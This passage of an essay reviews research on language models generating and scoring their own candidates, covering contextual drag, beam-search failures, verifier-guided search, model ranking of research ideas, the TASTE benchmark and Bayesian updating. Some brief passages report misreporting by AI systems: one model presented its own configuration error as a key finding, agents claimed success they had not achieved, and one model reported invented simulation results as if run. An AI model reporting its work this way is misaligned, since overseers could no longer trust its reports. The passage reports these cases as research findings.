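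Repeatedly revising an answer without new evidence is closer to the second pump example. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave language models incorrect draft solutions and asked them to check the drafts and then solve the problem. On ten hard competition problems, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52 to 18 percent. In a number puzzle, the models' new answers stayed structurally close to the wrong draft, and labeling the draft as wrong didn't remove the effect. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually fell, while a majority vote over independent answers became more accurate with more answers. Its errors were therefore partly shared along the chain, and errors grow fastest when they are shared. The much stronger Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 lost at most a few points on most of the competition problems.

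Revising solutions can also help. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had small models write eight solutions to each math problem, criticize and correct each one four times, and then vote. This usually beat voting on the original solutions or picking the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on one set of problems rose from 29 to 58 percent. Every method used eight solutions, but revision took more computing power because each corrected solution required thirteen calls to the model instead of one.

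Scores didn't rise steadily with more rounds of correction. On a smaller set of problems, the same model scored 25, 27.5, 32.5 and 27.5 percent after two, three, four and five rounds, and another model scored 45, 35, 42.5 and 40 percent. Each problem was worth about 2.5 points, so the drops between the fourth and fifth rounds are too small to show whether the fifth round did any harm.

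## Evidence from language models that search by their own scores

A language model can both generate the candidates in a search and score them, either by the probability it gives to each text or by choosing the better of two. Researchers can rarely compute the exact posterior of a scientific hypothesis, so the closest experiments use other measures of true value: translation quality, the right answer to a math problem, or experts' opinions of a research idea.

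### Wider search and worse translations

A neural translation program writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Beam search looks for a probable translation without examining every possible one. With a width of five, the program keeps the five most probable beginnings, extends each by every possible next token, keeps the five most probable results, and repeats until the translations are complete.

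Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles, in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), tested different beam widths on eight language pairs. Wider beams found translations to which the model assigned higher probabilities. Translation quality improved at first and then fell, mainly because the translations became too short. The best width ranged from 4 to about 30, depending on the language pair.

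In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used an exact search, which always finds the model's most probable output. For 51.8 percent of the sentences they gave an English–German translation model, that output was empty. On BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations, beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3 and exact search scored 2.1. Beam search did better because it usually missed the output the model rated highest.

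More search clearly led to worse choices here, but the optimizer's curse may not be the main reason. One rival explanation is length. If the model gives each token of a good translation a probability of 0.8, a 20-token translation has a probability of about 0.012 and a 40-token one about 0.00013. If the model gives the empty sentence a probability of 1 in 7,000, the empty sentence outscores the 40-token translation. Vague hypotheses outrank detailed ones for the same reason.

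The other explanation is that the most probable output can be atypical even if every probability is exact. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, although almost all actual sequences have about 60. Bryan Eikema and Wilker Aziz argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) that translation models have this property. Translations drawn at random from a model resembled human ones in length and other respects, while the most probable translation had such a small share of the total probability that it was almost an arbitrary choice.

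Scoring errors probably contributed too. Human translators almost never leave a translation blank, so a probability of one in 7,000 for the empty sentence is probably an overestimate. Alternatively, the model could have learned that probability correctly from faulty training data. Myle Ott and colleagues found a similar case in 2018, when wide beams often copied the original sentence because the training data contained some untranslated sentences.

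Designers can reduce the length problem by dividing the log probability by the number of tokens. In the example, the good translation then scores −0.22 at any length, while an empty sentence with a probability of one in 7,000 scores −8.9. Koehn and Knowles found that this correction helped, but very wide beams still lowered quality. Eikema and Aziz instead recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws many translations at random and picks the one most similar to the rest on average. This resembles adding up the probabilities of the four versions of "worn bearing" instead of ranking them separately.

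Minimum Bayes risk decoding still chooses a winner, so the optimizer's curse can affect its measure of similarity. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested this using neural networks trained to imitate human quality ratings as the measure. The network used to choose the translations rated them too highly compared with human ratings. Other networks of the same kind also rated them too highly, as one would expect if the networks shared errors. People rated translations chosen with a group of networks more highly than those chosen with one. Of all the experiments on translation, this one gives the best evidence of the optimizer's curse, because the human ratings were a second score that the search had not used.

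In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) applied beam search to whole reasoning steps. Two small models wrote solutions to math problems, and after each step a verifier, a second network built from the same model, chose which partial solutions to continue. A problem counted as solved if at least one finished solution was right. With one solution per problem, search guided by a verifier that checks each step beat plain repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points on grade-school problems. With 32 solutions, it was about 5 points behind on those problems and nearly 30 behind on competition problems. In a similar search with a verifier that predicts the final outcome, 77 to 89 percent of failures occurred because the verifier discarded every workable partial solution. Counting any correct solution as a success favors the variety that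 repeated sampling provides, so these losses don't prove that the verifier's top choice got worse. But when the researchers generated more candidates at each step and still kept only eight, results stopped improving and sometimes declined, which is direct evidence that widening the search can lead to worse choices, at least with small models and verifiers.

### Choosing research ideas

Programs that generate research ideas usually also have a model rank them. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model write 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, remove duplicates and rank the rest. Expert reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, each spending more than 100 hours. When reviewers rated the finished projects, ratings of the model's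 ideas fell further than ratings of the human ideas on every measure, which eliminated the model's lead.

This shows that the reviewers had overestimated the model's ideas, but the model's ranking may not be the cause. People rated the ideas both before and after they were carried out, so selecting by the model's score could inflate the first ratings only if the model and the reviewers made similar mistakes, such as overrating ambitious plans that don't work in practice. A simpler explanation is that the model's proposals seem better on paper than they are, however they are selected. Carrying out some of the ideas that the model ranked low would help distinguish the two explanations.

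*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a Google system that ranks hypotheses in a tournament. Agents debate two hypotheses at a time, and the system updates each one's Elo rating, as in chess. The best ratings rose as the system used more computing power. A search that keeps the highest-rated hypotheses would produce this rise even if their quality stayed the same, so it isn't evidence of overestimation or of better choices. Gottweis and colleagues also found that on difficult science questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were correct more often. But repeated matches can't remove a lasting bias toward one type of hypothesis.

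Other studies compare the models' ideas with what researchers do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) examined more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research. The models often found the directions a research community was working on, but they were worse at turning them into the concrete approaches it went on to pursue. They might therefore have more trouble refining a hypothesis than finding a promising general one. Because a proposal nobody has pursued can still be good, the study also included a blinded expert review. The study's main comparison doesn't test whether the models overestimated their own proposals, or whether generating more of them would have helped.

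The results also depend on the kind of judgment. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. It also mentions broader analyses in which AI showed better judgment about experiments than human experts did.

### What 60 percent agreement is worth

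*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between research ideas. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with an estimated 77 percent of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent, and the other models were close to chance.

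A simple model shows what these percentages would mean for a search. Suppose the true values and scores of proposals are jointly normal with correlation $r$. If someone picks two proposals at random, the better one gets the higher score with probability

$$p = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \sin\!\big(\pi(p - \tfrac12)\big).$$

An accuracy of 60 percent therefore implies a correlation of 0.31, and 77 percent implies 0.75. The reliability of the scores is $r^2$, or about 0.10 and 0.56. The proposal with the highest of $n$ scores is worth $r\,m_n$ standard deviations more than the average proposal, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal variables:

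| Accuracy on pairs | Correlation | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 | Gain, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 69% | 0.56 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

A judge with 77 percent accuracy gains as much from four proposals as a judge with 60 percent accuracy gains from a hundred. The weaker judge would need about a billion proposals to match the better judge's gain from a hundred. If the normal model holds, a wider search still improves the choice at any accuracy above 50 percent.

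Scoring errors would affect the forecast of the chosen proposal's value much more than the choice itself. If the scores were unbiased, the highest-scoring of 100 proposals would be overestimated by 7.3 standard deviations of true value at 60 percent accuracy and by 1.5 at 77 percent. TASTE can't test this prediction because it measures whether a model prefers the right proposal, not whether its score for that proposal is too high.

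The benchmark's pairs also differ from random ones. The spread of all the researchers' scores suggests that only about a quarter of random pairs would be two points apart, and those are the easiest to get right. Correcting for this under the same normal model, and treating the researcher's score as the true value, lowers the correlations to about 0.15 and 0.4, and the gains from 100 proposals to about 0.4 and 1.0 standard deviations.

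Other features of the benchmark probably make the models look worse than they are. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to cut 80 proposals per question to 20, and an AI agent then picked three for the researchers to score. If the tested models share Opus 4.6's preferences, the remaining proposals would be harder for them to tell apart. The labels are also noisy, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92. A commenter on the *TASTE* post estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had little time to think and couldn't search the web. With so few pairs, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. In the simple model, Fable 5's gain from choosing among 100 proposals could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1.5 standard deviations.

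A search over hypotheses compares different answers to the same question, and the models did worst on pairs of that kind. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score of 60 percent, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. If that rate held more generally, a wider search would choose steadily worse proposals, but 18 overlapping pairs are too few to establish that. Part of the problem was also that the models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told both researchers and models not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

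*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) found even less ability to choose between research directions. Fourteen models averaged about 51 percent on two kinds of research question. At that accuracy, the highest-scoring of 100 options would be less than a tenth of a standard deviation above average. On one kind of engineering question the models averaged 35.9 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.43, so the highest-scoring of 100 options would be about 1.1 standard deviations below average. However, the researchers constructed these questions for a test, and a model's accuracy might differ on the options its own search finds.

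### Models that judge their own work

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses earlier studies in which language models favored their own output. If a model overrates everything it writes by the same amount, the bias matters only when a search compares one of the model's hypotheses with one from another source. The same problem arises when a firm compares the winner of a test, whose measured result is inflated, with its well-tested default.

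Several things could cause this preference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* notes that a model's own output is sometimes better, although earlier studies found a bias even after accounting for quality. A model may also favor familiar text, or it may write in the style it considers good. In either case, the generator would tend to produce text that the scorer overrates, so the scores would be inflated before the search compared any candidates.

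Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set an output-length limit that was too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The model overestimated that finding, but nothing suggests that it had compared many possible findings before choosing it. A search that rewarded surprising results would tend to select mistakes of this kind.

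In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to find a machine learning technique that would match one from a recent paper the agents hadn't seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye's answer to the title's question is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". This suggests overestimation, but the agents may have failed because they never thought of a good technique, rather than because they chose badly among those they had.

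### Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule

All these judges make errors that a search can select, whereas an exact posterior has none. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how closely language models can match exact posteriors when new evidence arrives.

They first checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another, since a film can't be more likely to score at least 95 percent on a review site than to score at least 90. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules of probability more than half the time for almost every model and rule. When they asked the same questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 percent of cases and Gemma 4, a smaller open model, in one case out of 30. Many searches score each candidate in a separate call to the model, where the models were least consistent.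 Inconsistent scores must contain errors, but the test doesn't show whether a search would favor those errors.

In the next test, set in five artificial worlds, models had to use a series of experiments to identify which of eight classes an invented protein belonged to. They were given the prior, the distribution of the protein's hidden attributes in each class, and the distribution of experimental results for given attributes. From these they had to calculate the probability of each result for each class. Because the distributions were known, a program could compute the correct posterior and compare it with the model's answer after each experiment. The model also chose which experiment to run next.

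By the end, models that had to answer without reasoning first gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a program that used Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. The newer ones often identified the most probable class correctly but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning turned on, the newer models came very close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 did as well as the Bayesian program. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

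Filbry and colleagues then made the probabilities too complicated to work out with a formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported invented results as if it had. Once it could write and run Python code, its posteriors were again close to correct, and it matched the Bayesian program.

These experiments compare eight hypotheses at a time, so they don't show how the errors would behave in a wide search. They do suggest that applying Bayes' rule is no longer the main difficulty for a model that can reason and run code. In the pump example, such a model could easily calculate the worn bearing's posterior of 0.46 from the priors and likelihoods in the table. But for a pump that nobody has studied, it would have to estimate those priors and likelihoods itself, and a search for the highest posterior would favor explanations whose priors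 or likelihoods it had overestimated.
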